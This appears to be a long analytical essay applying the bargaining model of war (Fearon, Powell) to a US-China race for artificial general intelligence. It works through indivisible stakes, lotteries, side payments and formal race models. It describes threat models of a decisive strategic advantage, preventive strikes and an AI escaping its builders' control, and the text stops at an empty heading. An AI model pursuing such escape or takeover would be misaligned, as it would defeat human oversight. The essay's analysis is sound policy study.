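# Indivisible Stakes and Commitment Problems in the Race for Advanced AI

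## The bargaining model of war and the stakes of an AI race

The bargaining model of war is a theory in political science that treats war as a failed negotiation. Two states in a dispute, over a province or a throne for example, could settle it by agreement and avoid the loss of lives and wealth that fighting causes. The theory tries to explain why states sometimes fight anyway. One possible answer is that the thing in dispute cannot be divided, so no compromise exists. Many theorists doubt this answer and hold that a compromise nearly always exists, but that rivals fail to reach it because neither can trust the other to keep it.

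The disagreement matters for artificial intelligence because the United States and China are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Many officials and analysts describe AGI as a prize that cannot be shared. If they are right, the two countries may be able to negotiate only over how one of them loses. If the real obstacle is mistrust, a settlement exists but is hard to enforce.

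### War as a costly lottery

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, James Fearon (1995) asked why two sides fight instead of signing a settlement in advance, and most later work has kept this form of the puzzle. Scholars had tended to think that a war needs little explaining once each side expects to gain more than it loses. Fearon argued that fighting brings losses however large the expected gains, so both sides would do better to reach the war's final outcome without the war, and both know this before the fighting starts.

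His model has two states, A and B, and a stake with a total value of 1. A settlement gives A the share x and leaves B with 1 − x. If the states fight instead, A wins the whole stake with probability p and B wins it otherwise, but A loses cA and B loses cB from the fighting, whoever wins. War is thus a costly lottery, worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than p − cA to war, and B prefers any settlement that gives A less than p + cB. The settlements between those two limits, which both sides prefer to fighting, form the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, the total value that war would destroy.

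In Fearon's example, two players can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. If they cannot agree, they may fight for the whole sum, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each player (half of $100, minus the $20 cost). Neither should accept less than that, and any split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 leaves both better off than fighting. Unequal odds shift this range but do not shrink it. If one player has a 70% chance of winning, fighting is worth $50 to that player and $10 to the other, so both do better with a split that gives the stronger player between $50 and $90.

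The result rests on three assumptions. First, the states must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. Second, they must be risk-neutral or risk-averse, so that they value a sure half of the stake at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. (If a state is risk-averse, its certainty equivalent of the war, the sure amount it values as much as the gamble, falls below $30, and the range widens.) Third, the stake must divide finely enough for some feasible split to fall inside the range.

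The cost terms measure the cost of fighting relative to the value of the stake. The more a state values the stake, the smaller its cA for the same expected losses, so a state convinced that everything is at stake has a small cA even if it expects terrible losses. Leaders who expect AGI to transform the world value the stake very highly, so the bargaining range will look narrow to them, though it does not close so long as the stake can be divided.

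### Why rivals miss the bargain

Fearon found three mechanisms that could keep rational leaders from a settlement inside the range. The most familiar is private information. Leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and they can gain by bluffing. In the $100 game, two players who are each certain of victory both value a fight at $80, so no split of the $100 can satisfy both. Something like this preceded the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had the better intelligence service, and its leaders knew how much their army had improved. They could not usefully share this information, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it.

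A commitment problem arises when a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because at least one of them would later gain by breaking it. No authority above states punishes the breach, so a deal lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning no party gains by breaking it. Fearon's main case is preventive war, which a declining state starts before its rival grows too strong. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might gladly have promised restraint in the Balkans in exchange for peace, but once it was stronger it would have pressed harder there, and Austria would have had to put up with it. Fearon thought such a deal was so plainly unenforceable that nobody would bother to propose it. He claimed only that Germany's fear of Russia's growth made it readier to risk war, not that this fear caused the war by itself.

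Suppose that the $100 in the game arrives in yearly instalments of $10, and that each year's money is worth nine-tenths of the previous year's, so that the whole stream is worth $100 today. B now has even odds in a fight, which makes fighting worth $30 to it. Next year A's chance of victory will jump to 95 per cent. Fighting will then be worth less than nothing to B, and A will be able to keep every later instalment. Before the jump, A can hand over at most this year's $10, which is less than B expects from fighting, so B fights at once. Both would prefer a deal that gave B $40 worth of the stream, but nothing can hold A to it next year. In Fearon's general version, the declining state attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > cB(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of victory before and after the shift, δ is the weight of next period's payoff relative to this period's, and cB is the declining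 state's cost of war in units of one period's benefits. Roughly, an early attack is rational when the declining state's loss of power is large relative to the cost of war.

Fearon's third mechanism is the indivisible stake, which the rivals can award only whole or in a few fixed ways. His example is the Spanish throne, the immediate issue behind the Franco-Prussian War, which only one of two princes could take. If the $100 could go only whole to one player, the possible settlements would be $100/$0 and $0/$100. Neither falls between $31 and $69, so the player left with $0 would rather fight. But if fighting cost each player $60, a fight would be worth minus $10, and a player would do better to give up the whole $100. An indivisible stake therefore makes war rational only when the losses from war are small relative to the stake, a condition that may not hold between rivals with nuclear weapons.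 Fearon thought this mechanism the least convincing of his three, since states can usually pay each other or draw lots, and Robert Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, judged it probably best seen as a kind of commitment problem.

### What the United States and China are racing for

Definitions of AGI vary. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, let each contributor choose one. Most of the definitions described a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or above the human level, with some autonomy. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work. Fearon, who wrote a chapter for the same collection, considers "vastly exceeds human capabilities" more a placeholder than a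 definition. The Trump administration has made the term less clear by adopting "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. Analysts disagree about whether AGI would confer one.

The prize has four parts. The first is economic output, since a country whose machines did most cognitive work could grow much faster than its rivals. Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, imagines a gap in growth rates wide enough to change the global balance of power. The second is military, and Brundage raises the possibility that a state might come to believe a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. The third is control of the leading systems, because whoever holds the best models and chips can decide who else uses them and on what terms. The last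 is security from a rival's control. A state may want AGI chiefly so that its rival does not have it alone, and two states with only that motive would still race.

Some of these components would be easier to divide in a negotiation than others. Income can be split as easily as the $100. Security is harder to divide, because the margin that reassures one government may alarm the other. A winner-take-all prize is one whose whole value goes to the first to reach it, leaving the others little or nothing. Describing the stakes this way means assuming that all the components go to the same winner.

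By late 2026 the US and China were negotiating over AI while racing to develop it. In September President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, after which the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that both wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. No written statement from the talks contained that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent added that it would not affect the competition for supremacy, and three days before the summit the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those rented in data centres abroad, according to The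 Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins," as Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent* for The Epoch Times.

### War and the race as two costly contests

If the rivals do not agree on who gets what, two contests could decide it. One is a war to stop the leader. Brundage calls this a preemptive war, but in Fearon's terms it is preventive, because the attack is meant to keep a rival from acquiring a future capability. Brundage thinks AI makes such a war more likely because the strategic situation could change within weeks or months, leaving little time for diplomacy.

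*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is more doubtful about preventive war. Policymakers with no experience of a decisive advantage from AI may dismiss the idea as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's AI development, and strikes on data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But the article does not rule war out. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again if its rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems speed up their own improvement. Analysts differ dramatically on the likelihood of preventive war, according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), and no case yet exists that could settle the matter. Karl Mueller points out in his chapter of the RAND collection that leaders' beliefs about a rival's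 progress may matter more than its actual progress.

The other contest, the race, is already under way. Like a war, it awards the prize by a costly lottery, with money and neglected safety in place of battle losses. Brundage observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax safeguards if competitors did. He also writes that outside testing before a release had shrunk to days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for months. He grants that better testing procedures explain part of the change. His evidence comes from companies, so we can only infer that governments would cut corners in the same way, but the inference is reasonable where the same companies build the systems.

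Fearon's arithmetic also applies to an AI race, with the added risk of an accident. Suppose two rivals each spend $20 on an even race for $100. Racing is worth $30 to each, as fighting was. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that haste causes an accident that destroys the prize for both, the value of racing drops to $25 (nine-tenths of $50, less $20), and both sides do better with any safe split that gives each more than $25. Shared danger therefore widens the bargaining range, but only as far as the rivals believe in the danger. Spending narrows the range over time, because money already spent can't be saved by settling, so a settlement near the finish saves less than one at the start. Unlike a war, a race can begin without anyone deciding to start it, and it continues until somebody arranges for it to stop.

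A race can continue even when both sides expect to lose by it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two states that each choose when to deploy AGI. In what the paper calls the suicide region, deploying first has negative expected value because of the chance of ruin, but letting the rival deploy first is even worse, so both states keep racing. The paper concludes that voluntary pauses would probably fail because they would not change the payoffs. Powell defines a commitment problem as a game in which, for every equilibrium, some other outcome would be better for at least one player and worse for none. The suicide region fits this definition if the model has no better equilibrium. The finding depends on the model's assumed payoffs, not on observations of Washington or Beijing.

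Each diagnosis points to a different policy. If the prize truly cannot be divided and both governments think it worth the fight, no treaty will satisfy them, and their remaining options are to race, to deter the other side from attacking or exploiting a lead, or to strike first. If the trouble is a commitment problem, a treaty could work given ways to monitor both parties and punish cheating. Brundage proposes common safety standards, audits that rely on tracking scarce advanced chips, and loss of access to those chips for violators. *Demonstrating Restraint* explores a strategy in which the United States, as the likely leader, decides not to threaten its adversaries' existence even if its AI would allow it to, and tries to convince them of this beforehand. Sarah Kreps's diagnosis is closer to private information. In her chapter of the RAND collection, she argues that the chief danger comes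 from a long period in which no state knows how advanced its rivals are, and she recommends a faster and more open race, the opposite of what Brundage wants. A government that mistakes a commitment problem for an indivisible prize will probably never discuss inspections, because it will see no possible agreement for them to enforce.

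## The case that every indivisible stake hides a commitment problem

Fearon offered only two possible examples of an indivisible stake, abortion in domestic politics and the Spanish throne in international politics, and admitted that neither was wholly convincing. Powell argued that even when a stake must go entirely to one side, there are agreements both sides prefer to fighting, so indivisibility never causes a war by itself. If he is right, Washington and Beijing have something to negotiate over even if AGI is indivisible, and their problem is that neither can hold the other to an agreement.

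### Ways around an indivisible stake

Most issues between states have several dimensions, and Fearon thought that this alone made true indivisibility unlikely. A government that cannot have part of what it wants may accept a side payment of money, goods or a concession on another issue. Suppose that the $100 in Fearon's game is a single object that only one player can own. The players can still divide its value if the owner pays the other $40, which leaves them with $60 and $40, well inside the range of splits that both prefer to fighting.

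States have made such payments. Before the age of nationalism, princes often bought, sold and partitioned land, and in the nineteenth century the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Military threats in the US Senate apparently made Napoleon more eager to sell Louisiana. As late as 1898, President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it, which Fearon cites to show that governments still thought of territory as something they could buy. But no sale followed and the two countries went to war that year, so a possible payment does not guarantee a deal.

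Rivals who cannot pay each other could still take turns or draw lots. Fearon gives only one example of a lottery in use: Mafia dons apparently avoided costly internal wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. Construction contracts keep coming, so a family that refuses to accept one draw risks its place in later draws. Many disputes between states don't recur in this way, and a throne or a decisive technology may come up only once.

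Fearon imagined the two candidates for the Spanish throne alternating, perhaps with three years for the Hapsburg and one for the Hohenzollern. He assumed that nobody at the time had thought of proposing it. Alternating kings would have broken so many conventions that no government could have made it work at home. Domestic politics also made territory harder to trade. Rulers at the Congress of Vienna could exchange provinces more easily than negotiators after the First World War, partly because nationalism had changed domestic politics in between. Fearon concluded that many of the issues that lead to war are effectively indivisible, but usually because of domestic politics or some other mechanism, not the issues themselves.

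Fearon's objections show that states could nearly always construct a compromise, but they leave open what stops them. The obstacle need not be a commitment problem. A king who would lose his crown for agreeing to share a throne may refuse even if he trusts his rival completely. Powell argues more specifically that the obstacle is a commitment problem.

### Powell's costless lottery

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell considers a territory that cannot be divided between two states, A and B. If they fight, A wins with probability p, the war eliminates the loser, and the fighting destroys a fraction d of the territory's value. War is therefore worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. If the states instead agree to award the territory by lottery with the same odds, and nobody fights, the lottery is worth p to A and 1 − p to B. Both states therefore prefer the lottery whenever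 d is above zero.

If A has a 60% chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value, war is worth 0.48 to A (0.6 × 0.8) and 0.32 to B (0.4 × 0.8). A lottery with the same odds is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, a total that is 0.2 higher because the lottery destroys nothing. The lottery's odds need not match the odds of war. If both states are risk-neutral, A prefers the lottery to war when its chance of winning the lottery is above 48%, and B prefers it when A's chance is below 68%.

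Powell credits the idea partly to Fearon's remark about random allocation and to *War and the State* (2004), a then-unpublished manuscript by the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner. But Fearon had accepted that an indivisible stake could leave no bargaining range, and Powell denies it. They disagree because Fearon looked for an outcome that both sides prefer to war, while Powell looked for a procedure that both sides prefer to war before they know its result. When the stake must go whole to one side, there may be no outcome that both prefer, because the other side gets nothing. A lottery still belongs in the bargaining range if a procedure can count as a settlement.

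Powell then generalises the result to any costly way of settling a dispute, however complicated, which we can call the game G. A wins G with probability pA and B wins with probability pB. On average, G destroys a fraction dA of the value when A wins and dB when B wins. G is worth pA(1 − dA) to A and pB(1 − dB) to B, while a costless lottery with the same odds is worth pA to A and pB to B. For example, A might have a 30% chance of a quick victory that destroys a tenth of the value and a 30% chance of a slow victory that destroys three-tenths. Then pA is 0.6, dA is 0.2, and the contest is again worth 0.48 to A.

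The same reasoning applies to an AI race. The even race for $100 was worth only $25 to each side because of the spending and the risk of an accident. A coin toss for the right to build the system alone would be worth $50 to each, if it also removed the spending and the haste.

Powell compares the lottery to arbitration. Two companies in a contract dispute can go to court or to an arbitrator, who is cheaper. If each has roughly the same chance of winning either way, both gain by choosing arbitration. But the ruling has to be binding, because arbitration does little good if the losing company can ignore the ruling or go to court anyway. In Powell's view, rival states are like companies without a binding arbitrator.

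The lottery also works without Fearon's assumption that states are risk-neutral or risk-averse. Fearon compared a leader who prefers the gamble to a compulsive gambler who accepts a series of bets that he can expect to end in the loss of his state and regime, and named Hitler as a possible example. Suppose two such states each value a share x of the stake at x², so that half of it is worth only a quarter as much to them as the whole. With even odds and a fifth of the value lost, war is worth 0.32 to each (half of 0.8²). Neither will accept a share below about 0.57, because 0.57² is roughly 0.32. Two shares of that size add up to more than the whole, so no split can satisfy both. But both prefer a costless coin toss, worth 0.5 to each, because it offers the same gamble as war without the damage. Fearon pointed out this extension to Powell in correspondence.

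Powell makes the same point about large first-strike advantages and concludes that war has two rationalist explanations, private information and commitment problems, rather than three. Other scholars at the time argued that indivisible stakes were more common than Fearon had thought, especially when the stake was a sacred place or an ethnic homeland. Not all teachers have adopted Powell's shorter list. Lecture slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2023) present indivisible goods as one of three rationalist causes of war, alongside uncertainty and shifting power.

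### What the proof assumes

Powell's proof assumes complete information, which means that A and B put the same probability on each way the contest could end. Suppose instead that A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, B thinks it has a 70% chance, and war would still destroy a fifth of the value. A then expects war to be worth 64% of the stake, and B expects 56%. No lottery can give both sides chances that high, because they would add up to 120%. When war destroys a fifth of the value, a lottery can satisfy both sides only if their estimates of their own chances of winning a war add up to no more than 125%. This limit could matter in AI, where each government knows more about its own laboratories than about its rival's. But the obstacle in that case is private information, which Powell already counts as a separate cause of war.

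The states must also judge gambles by their expected utility, so that only the possible outcomes and their probabilities matter. A government that would accept defeat in war but not by lottery breaks this assumption. So might a government that compares every result with what it holds now and feels losses more than gains, as people do in prospect theory, a psychological account of choice. The political scientists Spaniel, Bils and Judd, whose model is discussed below, cite a 2007 finding by Butler that such reference points can make agreement impossible.

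Fighting must also be costly to whoever decides on it. Fearon set aside wars in which leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the costs, although he thought such cases very important in practice. If a leader bears none of the cost, d is zero for him and the lottery is no better than war. In an AI race, some of what is spent goes to data centres, chips and commercial models that have value whoever finishes first. Racing is therefore less wasteful than fighting, and the gain from a lottery is smaller. The risk of an accident may be a larger cost than the money.

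The last condition is that neither side values the fight itself. If A would gain honour worth 0.15 from fighting for the territory, war would be worth 0.63 to A, and a lottery that gave A a 60% chance of the territory would no longer satisfy it. A 65% chance would, and B would still prefer that lottery to war. Some lottery remains acceptable to both sides unless together they value fighting at more than 0.2, the amount that war would destroy. A people who think it a betrayal to gamble with the stake at all present a different problem, because for them the lottery itself brings a loss.

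### Why a split holds and a lottery does not

Even if all these assumptions are true, the lottery has a weakness that an ordinary split does not. Suppose first that the territory can be divided and that the balance of power never changes. A's certainty equivalent of war is 0.48 and B's is 0.32, so any split that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68 leaves both at least as well off as fighting. If A holds 0.55 this year, attacking next year would be worth only 0.48 to it. B holds 0.45, and attacking would be worth only 0.32 to it. Since neither side gains by attacking, the agreement holds without trust or a court to enforce it.

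Now suppose that the territory must go whole to one side and that the two states agree to draw lots for it. Both welcome the agreement before the draw. But A can expect 0.48 from war and B can expect 0.32, while the loser of the draw gets nothing, so the loser will fight unless something stops it. Both sides can foresee this, so the draw is worth the same to them as the war that would follow, and they have no reason to hold it.

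The table shows what happens in the four possible cases, with constant power and no side payments.

| | An outsider enforces agreements | Nobody enforces agreements |
|---|---|---|
| **The stake can be divided** | Peace, with a share of 0.48 to 0.68 for A | Peace, with the same shares |
| **The stake must go whole to one side** | Peace, by a lottery with a 48% to 68% chance for A | War |

War happens only when the stake is indivisible and nobody can enforce an agreement. A change in either condition is enough to prevent it.

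The loser has no reason to fight if war is costly enough, as it was when fighting cost each player $60 in Fearon's game. But a player facing that cost would give up the whole $100 even without a coin toss. So the toss does not prevent a war here, though it could still help decide who takes the money when both want it and neither would fight. War between the United States and China might well be destructive enough to remove the loser's reason to fight. But a coin toss over AGI would still not be self-enforcing, because the loser could break the agreement without going to war. It could go back to racing, which is worth $25 to it in the example above, while keeping the agreement gives it nothing.

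Fighting can also succeed where a lottery fails, because it changes what the loser can do. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the usual account of preventive war is incomplete because it does not specify how costly fighting resolves the commitment problem that started the war. In Powell's territorial example, war resolves the problem by eliminating the loser, so the winner does not depend on anybody's promise. The war destroys a fifth of the territory's value, but nobody can contest the result. An AI race gives the winner the same assurance only if the lead it wins amounts to a decisive strategic advantage. If the loser keeps its weapons and laboratories, the dispute remains open even after the race.

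### Turns and continuing payments

Taking turns works better than drawing lots because the side that is waiting still has something to lose. Suppose that A and B hold the territory in alternate years, and that each values next year's benefits at 95% of this year's. At the start of a year in which B holds the territory, A gets nothing now but expects to hold it next year and every second year after that. If permanent possession is worth 1, waiting is worth about 0.487 to A, slightly more than the 0.48 it could get by attacking, so the arrangement holds. If each side values next year's benefits at only 90% of this year's, waiting is worth about 0.474 and A attacks. Shorter turns or a larger share of the years for A would help.

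Taking turns divides the stake over time, so in this sense Fearon's alternating kings were a better idea than a coin toss between them. But turns work only if holding the stake doesn't change the balance of power. A government that had the only AGI for a year could use that year to make sure it never had to give it up.

The winner of a lottery can also make the result self-enforcing by paying the loser. Suppose that B wins the territory and pays A at least 0.48 of its value each year. A then can't gain by attacking. B keeps up to 0.52, and if it stopped paying it would face a war worth only 0.32, so it goes on paying. If A wins the draw, it needs to pay B at least 0.32 a year and can keep up to 0.68. With these minimum payments, the draw decides only who gets the 0.2 that war would have destroyed. A has a 60% chance of 0.68 and a 40% chance of 0.48, which averages 0.6, and B averages 0.4.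 These are the same values that Powell calculated for a lottery with perfect enforcement.

The payment has to continue, because if B paid A a lump sum at the start, A could keep the money and fight for the territory anyway. (France and Russia did not fight the United States for the land they had sold, but they probably expected little from such a war.) The payment must also come from something divisible, such as money, which restates Fearon's point about side payments. The arrangement lasts only while A can still fight. If owning the territory made B so strong that A could no longer threaten it, B could stop paying. Powell finds the same weakness in deals undermined by a large and rapid shift in power.

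### Whether indivisibility reduces to a commitment problem

Powell's conclusion follows from the definition of a commitment problem. Both rivals prefer a lottery to fighting, but the lottery fails because the loser would gain by breaking the deal. So a war over an indivisible stake involves a commitment problem. But indivisibility is still an important part of the explanation. States never have an authority above them to enforce their agreements, so the lack of an enforcer cannot explain why some of their disputes end in war and others do not. With constant power and full information, the two unenforced cases in the table differ only in whether the stake can be divided. It would be more accurate to say that an indivisible stake creates a commitment problem that a divisible one would not.

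Powell warned that "commitment problem" is a catch-all label that explains very little if different wars have in common only that the states could not bind themselves. The concept would be useful only if a few mechanisms accounted for many cases. He therefore showed that preventive wars, wars that begin because striking first brings an advantage, and wars over things that affect future bargaining power all share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. But his indivisible territory does not fit this mechanism, because the lottery fails even though the odds p stay the same throughout. By his own standard, the indivisible stake seems to need to be counted as a separate mechanism that produces commitment problems.

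A later paper, *Stall Wars* (Spaniel, Bils and Judd, 2020), supports this reading. It models wars in which one side fights to hold on to something for as long as it can, as the Tamil Tigers did in Sri Lanka, where they governed territory for more than two decades before they lost. Power is constant in the model, but war takes time, and one side cares more about the future than the other. Suppose A would win the war 90% of the time but would hold only a fifth of the territory while it lasted. A is patient and gives the period after the war 90% of the weight, while B is impatient and gives it only 30%. If the war also costs each side 0.1 a year, A will not accept a permanent share below 0.82, because it expects to win. B will not accept less than 0.52, because it could fight to keep its large share for years. These demands add up to 1.34, so no permanent split can satisfy both.

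B could keep four-fifths of the territory for as long as the war would have lasted, then hand most of it over, leaving A with nine-tenths. Using the same numbers, this deal is worth 0.83 to A and 0.59 to B, more than either would get from war. But when the time came to hand over the territory, B would rather fight to keep it, so A does not accept the deal. Spaniel and colleagues see a close connection with indivisible stakes, where a weighted coin flip would solve the problem if anyone could make it credible. They treat stalling as a distinct subclass of commitment problem because it involves no shift in power. The territory in their model is divisible, so a commitment problem can arise without indivisibility even when power stays constant.

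Domestic politics makes it even harder to treat every indivisible stake as a commitment problem. Powell describes a case in which rival factions inside a state cannot commit to a division of benefits among themselves, so the state goes to war when a single actor would not. Some of the obstacles Fearon had in mind may work this way. The obstacle to an alternating monarchy probably does not, since people would not accept the arrangement even if they expected everyone to keep to it. A theorist could call this a commitment problem too, because the government cannot bind its own public, but then the term would cover almost any reason for refusing a compromise.

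The distinction affects what American and Chinese negotiators should work on. If the only problem were a lack of enforcement, they would need inspections and penalties strong enough to make the loser of a lottery accept nothing. Since the problem also depends on the loser getting nothing, they could instead look for something divisible to give the loser every year. No outside body can force either country to keep a promise, so the second approach looks more promising as long as the loser can still fight or race.

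## The case that the AGI prize cannot be divided

If rivals award a prize by lottery, the winner can pay the loser each year not to fight, but it has reason to keep paying only while it fears a fight. Many of those who urge the United States to race think advanced AI would end that fear. They argue that a small lead could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, and that two rivals cannot both hold supremacy over each other. The winner would then have no reason to keep paying, and a government that foresaw this would accept almost any sacrifice to win.

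### How a small lead could become supremacy

The argument starts from an intelligence explosion, in which the country whose AI first does much of the work of AI research improves its systems faster than its rival does. The idea predates the current race. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for the prospect that states will race for technologies that give them a sudden increase in capability over others.

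Faster self-improvement widens the leader's advantage in capability but does not by itself lengthen its lead in time. Suppose one country is six months ahead and the other follows the same path. If capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If it doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable, though the rival is still only six months behind. The leader would have to use its advantage within those six months, by disarming the rival or stopping its programme. If it waited until progress levelled off, the rival would catch up.

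Some prominent people in the industry have argued that the advantage would be large enough. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as writing that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and that those who have it "will wield complete dominance over those who don't." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in 2024 for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", presumably a lasting version of the position the United States held when the Soviet Union collapsed. Also in 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first.

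A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls the race a "strict winner-takes-all game". The commentator argues that everyone shares the risk of extinction while "the prize of supremacy is exclusive to the winner", so the rational move is to ignore the risk. The claim that the prize is exclusive is easier to defend than the conclusion that ignoring the risk is rational. Washington and Beijing could split an income, but they could not split supremacy, because a country is supreme only if it can impose its will on the other and the other cannot do the same in return, which is impossible for either if they are equally strong.

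Katzke and Futerman accept the premise of a decisive advantage only to show what follows, and they state what it would require. Superintelligence would have to bring an extremely rapid leap in military capability. If progress were gradual, other states could build their own systems and stay roughly level, or see the danger early and interfere with the leader's project. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a state that can still retaliate does not have to obey. They chose superintelligence because it makes the clearest case. The case for an indivisible prize is weaker for AGI itself. A country might gain more from spreading AGI through its economy than from developing it first, and if AI spread gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, rivals could probably keep rough military parity.

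The premise also implies that winning would be more dangerous. An AI that could defeat a superpower's military would threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage would require very rapid growth in capability, the scenario in which theorists think loss of control is most likely. Even if the state kept control, the few people who directed the system would gain unprecedented power at home, probably more than democratic checks could contain.

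### How race models build in a single winner

Formal models of the race usually assume a single winner, so their results can't confirm that there will be one. They are more useful for working out how much depends on that assumption.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which each team chooses how much to invest in safety, and its performance is its capability minus that investment. The team with the highest performance wins, however small its lead, and its chance of avoiding disaster equals its investment in safety. If one team has a capability of 0.6 and invests 0.3 in safety, while another has a capability of 0.5 and invests 0.1, their performances are 0.3 and 0.4. The less capable and less careful team wins, and its technology has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

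Emery and colleagues thought this made winning too predictable, because progress can come from more computing power or better algorithms, and nobody knows in advance which decisions will pay off. In a preliminary draft, they let the better-performing team win only with some probability, which depends on its lead and on a parameter m that they call decisiveness. With the function that economists commonly use for such contests, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 73% when m is 10 and over 99.9% when m is 100. The earlier model corresponds to an infinite m.

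Emery and colleagues found that higher decisiveness makes a race at least as dangerous under most parameter values, because cutting corners on safety then raises the chance of winning by more. Lower decisiveness has two opposing effects. Laggards win more often, which adds to the danger because they skimp most on safety, but some competitors become more careful because they gain less by cutting corners. When competitors know each other's capabilities, the added care outweighs the danger from laggards, except among rivals who are nearly level. In the 2016 model, knowing rivals' capabilities could make sufficiently hostile teams more reckless. Emery and colleagues found that this held only when decisiveness was very high, and that at moderate levels openness was often safer than secrecy.

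But decisiveness in this sense measures how reliably the better competitor wins, not how much of the prize the winner takes. Even a coin toss, the least decisive contest possible, can give the whole prize to one side.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), comes closer to modelling the prize itself. In its model, exactly one of two countries develops AGI. That country receives A, and the other receives B, which is above zero because it can still adopt its rival's AGI. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c because the risk of catastrophe rises. The table gives the expected payoffs, Country 1's first, when A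 is 100, B is 20, x is 0.3 and c is 10.

| | **Country 2: baseline** | **Country 2: accelerated** |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

Each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 50 instead of the 60 they would get if both were cautious. This prisoner's dilemma arises whenever (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. With these numbers the left side is 16. If c were 20, accelerating alone would bring only 56, so two cautious countries would have no reason to accelerate. Mutual acceleration would also be stable, so each country would still need some assurance that the other would be cautious.

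The model supports the Lowy commentator's advice to ignore the risk only when the rival accelerates. Both countries then bear the cost c in any case, so a country gains nothing by taking it into account. If the rival holds back, the cost depends on what the country itself does, and ignoring it can be a mistake.

The gap between winning and losing drives the race in this model, so countries can race even if the winner does not take everything. With B at zero, the left side of the condition would rise only from 16 to 20. With B at 60, it would fall to 8 and the dilemma would disappear, even though one country would still develop AGI alone. Abraham and colleagues fix the gap in advance, so their countries can choose how fast to go but cannot agree to change A and B.

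Indivisibility has another effect in the version of the model that runs over many rounds. In ordinary repeated games, patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish cheats later. AGI arrives only once and ends the game, so there may be no later. If each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, two cautious countries have no reason to change course as long as

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

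where p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C is a country's interim return when both hold back, and F is its return when it accelerates alone. With the numbers above, the term in square brackets is 6. If AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving each round, C has to exceed F by about 0.67. If the chance is even, C has to exceed F by 6. Restraint becomes harder to sustain as the prize comes closer.

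*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, finds a race without assuming a decisive prize at the start. It begins with a single-round game between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Growth is easy to divide, so indivisibility can't explain the failure to cooperate in that game. Root then adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation, in the form of nonproliferation, becomes possible once the model includes cumulative dangers such as misuse and misalignment. Root is more pessimistic about repeated play than Abraham and colleagues, who found that it could help when interim returns favour caution. The modellers chose the payoffs in both cases, so neither result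 is evidence about how the two governments value the prize.

### Stakes that confer power

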